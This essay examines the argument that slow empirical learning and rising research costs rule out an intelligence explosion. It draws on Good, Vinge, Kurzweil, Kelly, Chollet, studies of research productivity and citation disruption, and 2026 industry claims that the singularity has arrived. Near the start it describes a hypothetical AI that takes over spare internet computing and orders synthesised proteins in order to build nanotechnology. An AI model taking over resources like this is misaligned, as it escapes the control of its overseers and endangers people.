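# Whether learning is exponential: the slow growth of empirical knowledge and the case against an intelligence explosion

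## The claim that learning stays slow while technology accelerates

The technological singularity is a hypothetical time at which machines improve so fast that people can no longer follow or foresee the results. Most accounts of it depend on an intelligence explosion, a rapid escalation in AI capability that comes from AI systems designing better AI systems. One family of objections is about knowledge rather than machines. Computers may keep improving exponentially, these critics say, and may even come to outthink people, but learning about the world will stay slow, because it comes from experiments that take time and because each discovery is harder than the last. Learning in this argument means the discovery of knowledge that nobody had before, whether a person, an institution or a machine makes the discovery. (What engineers do to a neural network is training, a different thing.)

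In *Thinkism*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly imagines that people recognise a smarter-than-human AI on the web on 12 February 2045, the 97th birthday of the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil. He says "not much" would happen the next day. He is arguing against a scenario in which the AI takes over the internet's spare computing power within hours, works out how to design artificial proteins a few hours later, and emails orders to laboratories that synthesise peptides. Two days later, a courier delivers proteins that assemble themselves into a device for building more advanced nanotechnology. Kelly calls the belief behind this scenario thinkism, the idea that enough intelligence can solve problems by thought alone. He argues that a machine could not learn how a cell ages just by reading, because the data that would settle the question do not exist yet and the experiments that would produce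 them take days, months or years.

Kelly thinks a machine smarter than people is probably possible, and he has "no doubt" that it could accelerate science. He objects to the claim that the results would be instant. He is therefore a more moderate critic than the example suggests, and he leaves open how much acceleration he would call an explosion.

### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

The explosion argument goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. His paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though most later writers date it to 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design even better machines, which could do the same. Good infers an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far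 behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would then be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Even if a machine could design a better machine, Good's argument depends mostly on how much better the new machine would be and how soon it would arrive. Suppose the first successor is 10% more capable than its designer, the next 5% more capable than the first, the next 2.5%, and so on. Every machine designs a better one, forever, but none is ever more than about 21% more capable than the original. An explosion needs gains that stay large enough from round to round, and rounds that don't lengthen enough to cancel those gains. Good also treats machine design as mental work. If design includes building things and waiting to find out whether they work, a machine could surpass people at all the thinking and still not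 be much quicker at the job.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, added a claim about speed to the argument at a NASA symposium. Vinge (1993) argues in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* that when intelligence greater than ours drives progress, it will create still more intelligent entities "on a still-shorter time scale". He said he would be surprised if this began before 2005 or after 2030. He thinks the best analogy is with evolution. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works, whereas people can run a "what if" in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such simulations much faster still would leave people as far behind as people left the animals.

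The analogy shows where Vinge and Kelly disagree. Someone who plans a river crossing in their head succeeds because they already know how water and logs behave. When nobody knows how something behaves, there is nothing to base a simulation on. Kelly accepts that computers will simulate atoms and cells, and that these simulations will run many times faster, but he insists that checking a simulated cell against a real one can go only as fast as the real cell does.

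Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. He holds that technology, like biological evolution before it, uses the products of each stage to build the next, so its pace rises exponentially. His main evidence is a plot of 49 calculating machines from across the twentieth century. Computer speed per unit of cost doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. He grants that progress in any particular technology follows an S-shaped curve and levels off, but he argues that another technology then takes over. He counts the integrated circuit as the fifth in that succession.

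The simple model behind the plot assumes that computing power is proportional to the stock of knowledge about how to build computers, and that this stock grows at a rate proportional to computing power. Both quantities therefore grow exponentially, like a bank balance earning compound interest. Kurzweil then adds that spending on computing also grows exponentially, which makes the growth rate itself rise.

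The slow-learning critics reject the second assumption, that doubling computing power doubles the rate at which knowledge accumulates, because it makes no allowance for time spent building, measuring or waiting. Kurzweil relies on a similar assumption when he imagines a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent than today's and working a thousand times faster, for whom a year "would be like a millennium". In that year they would do a thousand years of thinking, but their cell cultures would still have only one year to grow. However, the engineers whose progress Kurzweil plotted also had to build and test things, and computing power kept doubling anyway, so the need for experiments does not rule out exponential progress in every field.

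People often cite Good and Kurzweil together because their conclusions are similar, but their reasoning is different. Good argues from machines designing machines. His conclusion doesn't depend on a trend, so it would stand even if computing had stagnated for decades before the first ultraintelligent machine. Kurzweil extrapolates a trend that human engineers produced, and his forecast doesn't depend on machines taking over their own design on a particular day. The objection from slow learning therefore differs as well. Critics reply to Good that designing a better machine takes more than thought, and to Kurzweil that a trend in computing power is not a trend in knowledge.

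### Kinds of growth

Much of this turns on words about growth that people use loosely. Growth is linear when a quantity rises by the same amount in each period. It is exponential when the quantity rises by the same percentage in each period, so that the doubling time is constant, and super-exponential when that percentage itself keeps rising. A mathematical singularity is a point in time at which a growth equation reaches infinity. Some super-exponential growth has one and some does not. Here are four invented quantities, each starting at 1:

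| Period | Linear (add 1) | Exponential (double) | Super-exponential without a singularity (multiply by 2, then 4, then 8 ...) | Super-exponential with a singularity at period 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 64 | 2 |
| 4 | 5 | 16 | 1,024 | 3 |
| 5 | 6 | 32 | 32,768 | 6 |

The right-hand column follows the formula 6 ÷ (6 − t), where t is the period. It trails all the others for four periods, equals the linear column at period 5, and is infinite at period 6. Its first doubling takes three periods and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into six periods. The column that multiplies by 2, then 4, then 8 grows far faster at the start, but its value is finite at every period.

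Exponential growth can also be slow. In Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, the computer scientist Ed Felten gives the example of a bank account that earns 1% a year, which grows exponentially but takes about 70 years to double. Knowledge could grow this way and hardly seem to change pace within one career. Nobody can reliably tell exponential growth from linear growth using a short stretch of data, because a brief piece of an exponential curve looks like a straight line, as Kurzweil himself points out.

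Felten doubts that super-exponential growth is a realistic possibility, writing that virtually nothing in nature or society shows it over time. The AI researcher Paul Christiano disagrees in a comment beneath the post, noting that human population growth rose from 0.001% a year to 0.01%, then 0.1%, then 1%. He expects limits to stop the process eventually, but asks whether growth could first reach 10% or 100% a year, which he thinks most people would count as a singularity whether or not the equation reaches infinity. That seems the better question, because an enormous rise in the growth rate would still matter to the people living through it even if the rate then levelled off.

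### The five premises

Written out in full, the slow-learning argument runs as follows.

1. Knowledge has grown at a roughly steady rate, while the resources behind it have grown exponentially.
2. Each further discovery costs more than the last.
3. Experiments take calendar time that faster thinking does not shorten.
4. Better thinking cannot replace observation.
5. An intelligence explosion requires learning to speed up as intelligence grows.

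Therefore accelerating technology does not produce an intelligence explosion.

Premise 1 is a claim about history, and the word "steady" in it can mean two things. In the strong form, knowledge grows linearly, as the AI researcher François Chollet claims of science in general. In the weaker form, knowledge grows by a constant percentage, which is exponential growth. The premise then depends for its force on a comparison with research effort (researchers, money, equipment and computing), which has grown greatly without a matching increase in the pace of results. Premise 2 gives a reason. If research productivity, the progress made per unit of research effort, keeps falling, then it takes more and more effort just to maintain the same pace.

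Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, grants in *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun* (2026) that research productivity has fallen in most countries for half a century while the number of researchers has grown rapidly. But he argues that AI can change this by taking over part of the researchers' work. This is a fair reply to premises 1 and 2, which both describe research by people. If human science needs ever more effort to keep its pace, a machine that supplies large amounts of research labour looks like a remedy.

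Premises 3 and 4 are both needed to block that reply. Vinge distinguishes a mind that merely runs faster than a human one, which he calls weak superhumanity, from a mind that is better in kind. He doubts that speed alone is worth much, and asks whether a dog's mind, run very fast for a thousand years of doggy living, would arrive at any human insight. Waiting time, the calendar time between the start of an experiment and its result, is plainly an obstacle for the fast mind. It is less of one for the better mind, which might need one experiment where people need fifty. So the critic has to add premise 4, that even the better mind must make observations. That is hard to deny, but the argument needs a stronger claim, that better thinking cannot greatly reduce the amount of observation a discovery takes, and this is much less obviously true. Premise 3 also has a gap, because a laboratory that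 cannot shorten an experiment may be able to run a thousand of them at the same time.

Premise 5 links learning to AI. Without it, an intelligence explosion could still happen even if the other four premises were true, provided AI systems can improve a long way using what people already know or quick experiments run on computers. Kelly's examples of the ageing cell, the fusion reactor and the particle collider don't cover that possibility.

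### Three conclusions that are easy to confuse

"There will be no singularity" can mean at least three things, and the evidence for one of them is often weak evidence for another.

It can mean that no growth curve will reach infinity. Kurzweil agrees, writing that growth rates "remain finite, albeit extraordinarily large". Felten knows of no theoretical basis for expecting a curve to reach infinity. This conclusion doesn't require the five premises, and it settles little, because AI capability could multiply a thousandfold in a year and still be finite.

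It can also mean that AI capability will not grow explosively. This contradicts Good's argument, and it is the conclusion the five premises are meant to support.

It can also mean that medicine and industry will not change suddenly, even after a superhuman AI exists. Kelly's example supports this reading best, because his cases are cancer, ageing, fusion and nanotechnology, and his prediction of "not much" for the next day is about the world outside the computer.

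Scepticism about rapid progress can be right about medicine and wrong about AI capability. If AI systems redesigned themselves very quickly inside data centres, but cancer drug trials still took years because tumours grew no faster, Kelly would have described hospitals correctly and AI companies badly. AI could also improve at a steady pace and still upend an industry within a couple of years, once it became cheap or reliable enough to use. Premises 3 and 4 bear directly on hospitals and factories, but they bear on AI capability only if premise 5 holds.

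### The claims of 2026

For most of its history, this argument was about a distant date. In 2026, several leading figures in the AI industry said publicly that the singularity had begun or nearly begun, though they did not all mean the same thing by it.

Shivam's *AI singularity explained* traces the sequence of claims up to July. On 20 May, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind placed humanity "in the foothills of the singularity" and described current AI agents as a dress rehearsal. Elon Musk posted "We are in the Singularity" on 22 July. In a podcast released on 25 July, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said, "We're now, like, in the singularity." ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) takes this to mean that AI has reached the point where it can improve itself. Altman had been more careful in a June 2025 essay, quoted by Shivam, where he described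 a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to improve AI, and said that this was different from a system updating its own code with complete autonomy.

Clark went further than any of them, telling a meeting of the International Monetary Fund in Bangkok on 17 October that "the singularity is here" and to expect science as a whole, not only AI, to speed up in the coming years. He pointed to AI contributions to open problems in mathematics, to viruses and drug candidates that researchers had designed with AI, and to AI systems that operate laboratory equipment remotely. This contradicts the slow-learning view on medicine and industry as well as on AI. Clark calls his evidence so far "first signs" and "evocative examples", which is about right, because the examples show that AI can contribute to science but don't settle the dispute over the rate of progress.

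By 21 November, *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) was reporting a belief among Silicon Valley's leaders that AI now drives change faster than people can keep up. The day before, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem about the zeros of a function, which he said he had found with the company's Claude model. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) gives Musk's response on 22 November as "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived." Yann LeCun, an AI researcher and persistent sceptic, answered that no car could yet drive itself in all conditions, though most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* quoted Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, as writing that "Superintelligence is arriving", and noted that nobody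 had yet verified Alpöge's proof.

Musk and LeCun were talking past each other in a way Kelly would recognise. Thought alone can produce a proof, so even if this one turns out to be correct, it is weak evidence about problems that require observation.

Many people doubt the announcements for other reasons. In The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom sees the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement but compares working with current systems to working with a brilliant recruit who is always on the first day of the job. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complains that the executives have not defined their terms. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip-maker Nvidia, dismissed talk of the singularity as "made up" after saying in March that human-level AI had effectively arrived.

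In early November METR, an independent research firm that measures AI capability, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving almost twice as fast as a year before, as The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026) reports. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for most of the acceleration. *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, a post on the economics blog Noahpinion, cautions that the estimate relies on Anthropic's own index of capability and on data that outsiders cannot see. As a counterpoint, it cites several writers who find diminishing returns in AI research, among them the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas. Even if the estimate is right, one near-doubling of the pace does not show whether the growth rate will keep rising or has risen once and will now stay constant.

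Governments have a stake in whether slow learning limits AI research as well as medicine. More than 1,100 researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta asked them in July to prepare tools for slowing frontier AI development, Shivam reports, and some members of the US Congress now want a pause. Much of the urgency comes from the fear that recursive self-improvement will accelerate out of control. If slow learning limits both fields, governments probably have years to watch and respond. If it limits only medicine, AI capability could advance rapidly while the cures people hope to get from it arrive at about the old pace.

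## Whether knowledge has grown linearly or exponentially

Premise 1 of the slow-learning argument is that the resources behind science have grown exponentially while knowledge has grown roughly linearly. The growth in resources is easy to check by counting researchers, laboratories and computers. Knowledge is harder to measure because it has no agreed unit. People use papers, patents, important discoveries or effects on human life as proxies, and whether growth looks linear or exponential depends heavily on which proxy they choose.

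### Papers, patents and people

The classic case for exponential growth comes from Derek de Solla Price, a physicist turned historian of science. In *Science Since Babylon* (1961) and *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), he showed that the number of scientific journals had grown about tenfold every fifty years since the mid-eighteenth century, doubling roughly every 15 years. The number of scientists had grown similarly. If that number doubles every 15 years and a career lasts 45, seven out of every eight scientists who have ever lived are working at any given time. Price predicted that the curves would level off into an S shape, because at that rate scientists would eventually outnumber people.

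Price also estimated that the number of important discoveries doubles about every 20 years, which is slower than the literature but still exponential. Over a century, the literature would grow about a hundredfold and important discoveries about thirtyfold. But the estimate depends on which discoveries are listed as important, and later lists have given very different results.

François Chollet objects to this whole family of counts in *The Singularity is not coming* (2012). The number of patents filed each year, he argues, measures how many people work in a field and not how fast the field advances. The average scientist writes about as many papers as before, so ten times as many scientists will produce about ten times as many papers, whatever they find out. On his figures, the number of scientists doubled roughly every 50 years from 1500 to 1900 and then grew about tenfold every 50 years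 during the twentieth century. Yet nobody understood physics "50 times better" in 1990 than in 1940, and he suspects that the fifty years before 1940 achieved slightly more. Computers had become a million times faster since 1960, while knowledge of computer science had become only "a few times broader". (He explains the gap with a model in which discoveries get harder about as fast as resources grow.)

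Chollet is right about the counts, and AI has made the problem worse. Persuasion's *The Real Reason Science Is Broken* describes a study of 41 million papers in which scientists who adopted AI tools published three times as many papers as others, while the range of topics studied shrank by nearly 5%. These scientists probably weren't learning three times as fast.

But bad evidence for exponential growth doesn't show that growth is linear. In 2012, Chollet's evidence for linear growth was mostly "the general impression you get", and it's hard to know what understanding physics 50 times better would mean. In an interview, *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, he suggests a better test, which is to put significant discoveries on a timeline and see whether they become more frequent. If scientific output were growing exponentially, major discoveries should become either more frequent or more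 important. Several researchers have tried similar tests.

### Ranking the Nobel Prizes

The best-known attempt to measure the growth of knowledge is a 2018 survey by Patrick Collison, a technology entrepreneur, and Michael Nielsen, a physicist. They showed scientists pairs of Nobel-winning discoveries from their own fields and asked which was more important. *Science is getting harder* gives the example of a physicist who might have to choose between giant magnetoresistance, which won in 2007, and the Compton effect, which won in 1927. In physics, 93 academics judged 1,370 pairs. A decade's score is the probability that a discovery from that decade would be judged more important than one from another decade.

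Physicists rated discoveries from the 1910s to the 1930s, during the quantum revolution, the highest, and scores have broadly fallen since. In chemistry and medicine, discoveries from the second half of the twentieth century scored higher than those from the first, though *Science is getting harder* finds no obvious trend within the second half. Research effort grew enormously over the same decades, so if the best discoveries had improved in proportion, the scientists rating them should have noticed.

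Chollet later added a note to his essay saying that the survey supports his hypothesis, but it supports only part of it. The Nobel committees give one prize per field each year, whether scientists made one great discovery in that field or fifty. The survey therefore compares the quality of the best discoveries and can't show how many good ones there were. If great discoveries had become ten times as common, most of them would be missing from the comparison. A defender of Chollet could fairly reply that the best of a larger number of discoveries should look more impressive, and in physics they don't. Still, older discoveries have had longer to prove their worth, and the judges' rankings don't show how much better one discovery is than another.

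The graph stops at the end of the 1980s. Collison and Nielsen, in a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Science is getting less bang for its buck* (2018), explain that only three discoveries made since 1990 had won by then, too few to judge, though they find the scarcity itself suggestive. UnHerd (2018) gives the same figure for physics alone. The waits have lengthened. Before the 1970s, about 90% of awards went to papers less than twenty years old, and by 2015 the ten-year average was closer to 50%. UnHerd suggests that either committees have become more cautious or science has slowed. But faster progress could also lengthen the waits, because a backlog would build up if committees could reward only one discovery a year and worthy discoveries arrived faster than that.

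### Innovations and milestones

In *A Possible Declining Trend for Worldwide Innovation* (2005), Jonathan Huebner, a physicist who worked for the US Navy, took more than 7,000 events from a published history of science and technology, counted them by decade and divided by the world's population. Innovations per person peaked in 1873. By 2005 the rate had fallen to about seven a year per billion people, roughly the same as in 1600.

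Huebner's result depends mostly on dividing the number of innovations by population. The world had a little over half a billion people in 1600 and about 6.5 billion in 2005, so the same rate per head means about 4 innovations a year in 1600 and about 45 in 2005. On his figures, then, the total pace of innovation rose more than tenfold. His result is evidence that innovation has not kept up with population, which is different from linear growth. Historians may also leave out recent work because nobody knows yet whether it will matter.

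Theodore Modis, a physicist who became a business forecaster, worked on a much longer timescale. For *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002), he collected more than a dozen lists of the great events since the Big Bang and merged them into 28 milestones. He defined a milestone's importance as the amount of change it brought multiplied by the time until the next one, and he assumed that all 28 were equally important. On that assumption, change was greatest where the milestones are closest together, which is near the present.

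An exponential curve and an S-curve whose steepest part falls around 1990 both fit these points well. Kurzweil has used Modis's milestones as evidence of acceleration, whereas Modis prefers the S-curve and expects milestones to become rarer. The data are not enough to choose between them, because an S-curve looks exponential until about halfway up. The assumption that the milestones are equally important is also doubtful. People remember recent events in more detail than ancient ones, so a list made in 1900 would probably have had more milestones close to 1900.

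### The dispute over disruptive papers

Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk avoided lists of great events by using citations. Their study appeared in *Nature* in 2023, after a preprint, *The decline of disruptive science and technology* (2021). It covers about 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents, and relies on a score called the CD index. The idea is that a disruptive paper makes earlier work irrelevant, so later authors cite it without also citing the papers it built on. Park and his colleagues looked at who cited what in the five years after publication and calculated

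CD = (F − B) ÷ (F + B + R),

where F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite both, and R is the number that cite only its references. If ten later papers cite only the new paper, four cite both and six cite only its references, the score is (10 − 4) ÷ 20, or 0.3. The maximum is 1, for a paper that completely displaces what came before, and the minimum is −1.

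The average score fell in all the major fields, fastest in the early decades, and levelled off for patents after about 2000. The range of words in titles also narrowed. Newspapers and politicians took the result to mean that scientific progress was slowing.

If a database lists no references for a paper, B and R are both zero, and the formula gives the paper a score of exactly 1 as soon as anybody cites it, however ordinary it is. In *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024) found 972,161 papers with a score of 1 in the original data. A bug in the plotting software had hidden these papers from the original study's histograms, though not from its averages. When Holst and colleagues removed them, the decline almost disappeared for papers and shrank substantially for patents. They then checked random samples of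 100 papers and 100 patents recorded as having no references, and found that 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents did have them. They attribute most of the measured decline to improvements in the databases.

Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, answer that their critics used poor data. About a fifth of the works that they could match to better records were not research. The sample included editorials, obituaries, 456 "For Dummies" guides and 24 Curious George picture books, which are kinds of work that never have references. Of the 100 papers the critics had checked by hand, 48 were also in the database behind the *Nature* study, and that database correctly listed the references for 45 of them. When Park and colleagues removed every work without references from the critics' dataset, average disruptiveness still fell by 15.5 percentile points between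 1945 and 2010.

They also ran the critics' statistical model on their original data and found a drop of 0.082 in the CD index. This is about the gap between an average paper and a Nobel-winning one, and a rise of the same size would lift a middling paper to the 93rd percentile. It is also about 4% of the index's range, which runs from −1 to 1. Most papers score close to zero, so a small change in score can mean a huge change in rank. Whether the decline is large therefore depends on whether one cares about score or rank.

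*Nature* published the critique and a reply on 12 August 2026, according to The Economist's *Maybe scientific progress isn't slowing after all*. By then the critics had softened their claim. Their preprint called data errors "the hidden drivers" of the decline, but the published title says only that errors can drive part of it, as quoted in the heading of Park, Leahey and Funk (2026), *Reply to: Dataset Artefacts Can Partially Drive the Measured Decline in Disruption*. Park's team maintains that the decline "is still there and it is large", according to INSEAD, the business school where he works. Outsiders cannot easily check the original calculation because, Park and colleagues say, licensing rules kept them from publishing the paper-level data. Curry and Waltman (2026), in *Disruption eruption*, see the dispute as a reason for more open methods in research about research.

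The decline is probably real, then, though smaller than the first graphs suggested. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists 105 studies, the large majority of which report a decline. The team includes all three people who wrote the disputed study, and it found most of the 105 by searching for work that cites those three or the inventors of the method, so the sample is not neutral. But some of the studies don't use citations. One analysed the text of US patents and found that their average disruptive potential had fallen to about a quarter of its peak by 2010.

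Other entries on the list make the pattern harder to interpret. Researchers have found falling disruptiveness in Japanese woodblock prints, Brazilian forró music and mobile phones, where each firm's first products were the most disruptive. The decline in woodblock prints seems unlikely to have happened because nature became harder to investigate. Early items in any collection have few predecessors to resemble, so this kind of score may fall as a field matures, regardless of what its practitioners are learning. Exceptions to the decline include young or fast-moving fields, such as fetal surgery and, after 2014, AI research.

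People also disagree about what the score measures. *Is science really running out of disruption?* (2026) summarises a paper by Jens Newig and thirteen co-authors, who argue that in the social sciences a high score usually reflects missing citations or old ideas under new names. Even a real decline could come from an ageing workforce rather than from harder problems. Hindustan Times' *Why science is becoming less innovative* reports on a study of 12.5 million scientists by Haochuan Cui, Yiling Lin and others, which found that scientists become less likely to produce disruptive work as they age.

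A simpler difficulty for premise 1 is that all these trends are averages. If the average paper becomes half as disruptive while the number of papers quadruples, the total doubles. *Innovation by Displacement* (2025) comes closer to the right question because it counts highly disruptive papers instead of averaging over all papers. Their number stayed about the same from 1965 to 2020 despite the rapid growth in publishing. If each such paper adds a similar amount to knowledge, the total grows linearly, as Chollet claims. This is the best evidence for his view in this literature, but it depends on a fixed cut-off on a contested index. Over the same period, the number of highly novel papers, meaning those that combine earlier work in unusual ways, grew rapidly. The study finds that novel papers draw short bursts of attention while disruptive ones influence research for much longer. That is a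 good reason to prefer the count of disruptive papers, but whether growth looks linear still depends on which kind of paper is counted.

### A grandmother's lifetime

Some critics judge the growth of knowledge by changes in how people live rather than by citations. In *Singular Simplicity*, the philosopher of science Nordmann (2008) compares his own life with his grandmother's. She lived from the 1880s to the 1960s and saw the arrival of electric light, telephones, cars, aeroplanes, nuclear power, plastics, most vaccines and all antibiotics, while child mortality in industrialised countries fell by 80%. Nordmann, born in 1956, can point to computers, the contraceptive pill and a Moon landing "with little to come of it". He concludes that he has seen less technological progress than his parents did, let alone his grandparents.

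Readers of the article objected that anyone can make such a list support the conclusion they want. One of them, posting as TomC, started with the same impression as Nordmann but changed his mind as he wrote down what had appeared since about 1957. His list has well over a hundred items, including pacemakers, MRI scanners, container shipping, satellite navigation and the web. Another reader, Julien Couvreur, jokingly pointed out that the article's illustrated timeline had a very large light bulb and a very small personal computer. Lists without pictures have a similar problem, because the author has to decide whether the web counts as one invention or fifty.

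The child-mortality figure is better evidence than the lists because it doesn't depend on anyone's taste in inventions. But an 80% fall could be from 200 deaths per thousand children to 40 or from 40 to 8, and the first saves five times as many children per thousand. Mortality also depends on how quickly clean water and vaccines reach people, as well as on when somebody discovered how they work. Similarly, Nordmann's grandmother lived through the spread of electricity, but much of the science behind it was developed before she was born.

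Economists use a broader measure, productivity growth, which is the yearly rise in what an economy produces from the same labour, equipment and land. Ritter (2026), in *What Does It Mean for Science to Slow Down?*, notes that US productivity growth is lower than in the 1950s and 1960s even though research has expanded. This supports the weaker reading of premise 1 but counts against the stronger one, because steady productivity growth is exponential even when it is slow. Productivity also misses a lot of knowledge. The science writer Philip Ball, in The New World, cites the evidence for the Big Bang and the discoveries of dark energy and the Higgs boson as transformative science with no obvious effect on economic growth.

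### Computer chess and the choice of scale

Progress seems easier to measure in chess, because players have an established measure of skill, the Elo rating. In a post for Princeton CITP, Ed Felten shows that the rating of the best chess programs rose almost linearly for more than thirty years. Over the same period, the computing power behind them grew exponentially, at around 60% a year, and the algorithms also improved exponentially. Felten argues that if designing better machines works like this, exponentially better designers would produce only linear improvement, and Good's intelligence explosion would not happen.

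The trouble is that the Elo scale itself helps to make the line straight. Ratings have meaning only through the results they predict. If one player is 100 points above another, the stronger player should take 64% of the points when they meet, with a draw counting as half a point. In general, a lead of d points means odds of 10 to the power d/400. Each further 100 points therefore multiplies the odds by about 1.78. Felten puts the historical rate at about 50 points a year, so a program's results against a fixed opponent, the program it started from, would develop like this:

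| Years | Rating gained | Odds against the original program | Share of points won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 100 | 1.8 to 1 | 64% |
| 4 | 200 | 3.2 to 1 | 76% |
| 8 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 16 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99% |
| 24 | 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

All three columns describe the same programs playing the same games, but the rating rises linearly while the odds rise exponentially, doubling about every 2.4 years. The share of points rises quickly and then flattens, as if progress had nearly stopped.

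Any quantity that grows linearly can be rescaled to grow exponentially, and the reverse. Felten accepts this in Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), where he calls the exponential version of Elo "ExpElo" and agrees that its predictions are identical. He keeps Elo because it seems the more natural measure of skill. Arpad Elo proposed it long before anyone was arguing about AI, chess officials adopted it, and the US Chess Federation divides players into classes 200 points wide. These are good reasons to use Elo at a tournament, but they don't show that going from 1,400 to 1,600 adds as much chess skill as going from 3,200 to 3,400, which is what "linear improvement" has to mean if we are to learn anything about intelligence from it.

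A reader, Sami Liedes, replied that we can only rank players from worse to better, and that any numbers attached to the ranking are arbitrary. Felten thought this was arguably correct for chess but said that many other tasks have a natural measure, such as the error rate in image recognition. Error rates have the same problem, though. If a system's error rate falls from 10% to 1% and then to 0.1%, we can say that its accuracy rose by nine percentage points and then by 0.9, or that it became ten times more reliable twice. Which description is more appropriate depends on what the system is used for, such as sorting holiday photographs or steering a car.

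Chess has a ceiling as well. Suppose a player makes a mistake in 1% of positions and a game lasts fifty moves. About half of that player's games will contain no mistakes, and in those games even a perfect opponent can do no better than break even. The player therefore takes at least a quarter of the points, so a perfect player would be rated no more than about 200 points higher. Felten cites research by Ken Regan that places perfect play at around 3,600. The best programs were then rated about 3,400 to 3,500, and he expected progress to flatten within a few years on either scale. Programs with nothing left to learn about chess would stop improving however intelligent they were, so a flat curve of this kind is poor evidence about fields where much remains to be learned.

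Current charts of AI progress have the same ambiguity. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many test results into a capabilities index that rises in roughly straight lines. METR measures the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system can complete with a 50% success rate, and this length rises exponentially. The two measures rank AI systems in much the same order, but people who look at only one of them can reach opposite views about whether an explosion is under way.

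### Claims that hold on any scale

Changing the scale stretches or squeezes a graph's vertical axis but doesn't change the dates or the order of better and worse, so it doesn't affect claims that rely only on these. For example, whether programs took ten years to get from one level to another doesn't depend on the numbers given to the levels, as long as each level is defined by what a program at that level can do. The same is true of claims about how much effort a given gain took. At 50 rating points a year, building a program that scores 64% against its predecessor took two years, while computing power grew about 2.6 times. This is true whether strength is measured in ratings or odds.

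The words "linear", "exponential", "slowing" and "twice as good" have a definite meaning only when the thing being measured has its own unit and a real zero. Deaths, tonnes of wheat and calculations per second meet this condition, but understanding of physics and intelligence don't. So Chollet's claim that scientific progress is linear is neither definitely true nor definitely false until someone says how to measure progress, and the same applies to the singularity enthusiast's claim that it is exponential.

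The critic can avoid the troublesome word by restating premise 1 as the claim that advances of a stated kind have not started to arrive faster, although research effort has multiplied. The Nobel survey in physics and the constant number of highly disruptive papers support this claim, despite their faults, and so do the productivity figures. Huebner's total count is evidence against it. The restated premise is weaker than Chollet's, since it gives no basis for extending a straight line into the future. But researchers can test it by taking one well-defined gain at a time and measuring how much effort each repetition of it required.

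## Why later discoveries cost more

Four economists have measured this for computer chips, crops, medicine and the whole US economy. Their results are the main evidence for premise 2, that each discovery takes more effort than the last.

### Counting the researchers behind each gain

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, start from a simple identity. The rate at which something grows equals the number of researchers working on it multiplied by their research productivity, so

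research productivity = growth rate ÷ number of researchers.

If 100 plant breeders raise wheat yields by 2% a year, and a generation later it takes 200 breeders to do the same, research productivity (the growth rate per researcher) has halved. Many economic models assume that research productivity stays constant, in which case a fixed number of researchers could keep an economy growing exponentially forever.

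The economists calculate the number of researchers by dividing spending on research by the average earnings of university graduates. The result is the number of graduates the money could have hired, not a headcount. A laboratory that spends $10 million when graduates earn $100,000 counts as 100 researchers, even if half the money goes on equipment. This makes some allowance for talent, because a field that expands by hiring weaker researchers can pay them less, so each adds less to the count.

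Their best-known case is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, or grows by about 35% a year. They treat that rate as constant between 1971 and 2014, while research effort rose 18-fold. Each doubling therefore took about 18 times as many researchers at the end of the period as in the early 1970s. The journal version, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), gives the same figure. Other ways of adding up the industry's research budgets put the increase between 8-fold and 26-fold. For Intel alone it is 347-fold, but Intel did only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971, so that number mostly reflects the company's own growth.

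Here are some of their other results:

| What improved | Period | Rise in research effort | Change in research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corn yields (seed research only) | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | fell 52-fold |
| Corn yields (seeds and crop protection) | 1969–2009 | 5-fold | fell 12-fold |
| Cotton yields (seeds and crop protection) | 1969–2009 | 1.7-fold | rose 1.7-fold |
| Survival from all cancers (per publication) | 1975–2006 | 3.5-fold | fell 1.2-fold |
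| Survival from all cancers (per clinical-trial publication) | 1975–2006 | 14-fold | fell 4.8-fold |
| Deaths from heart disease (per publication) | 1968–2011 | 5-fold | fell 5-fold |
| Productivity of the US economy | since the 1930s | 23-fold | fell 41-fold |

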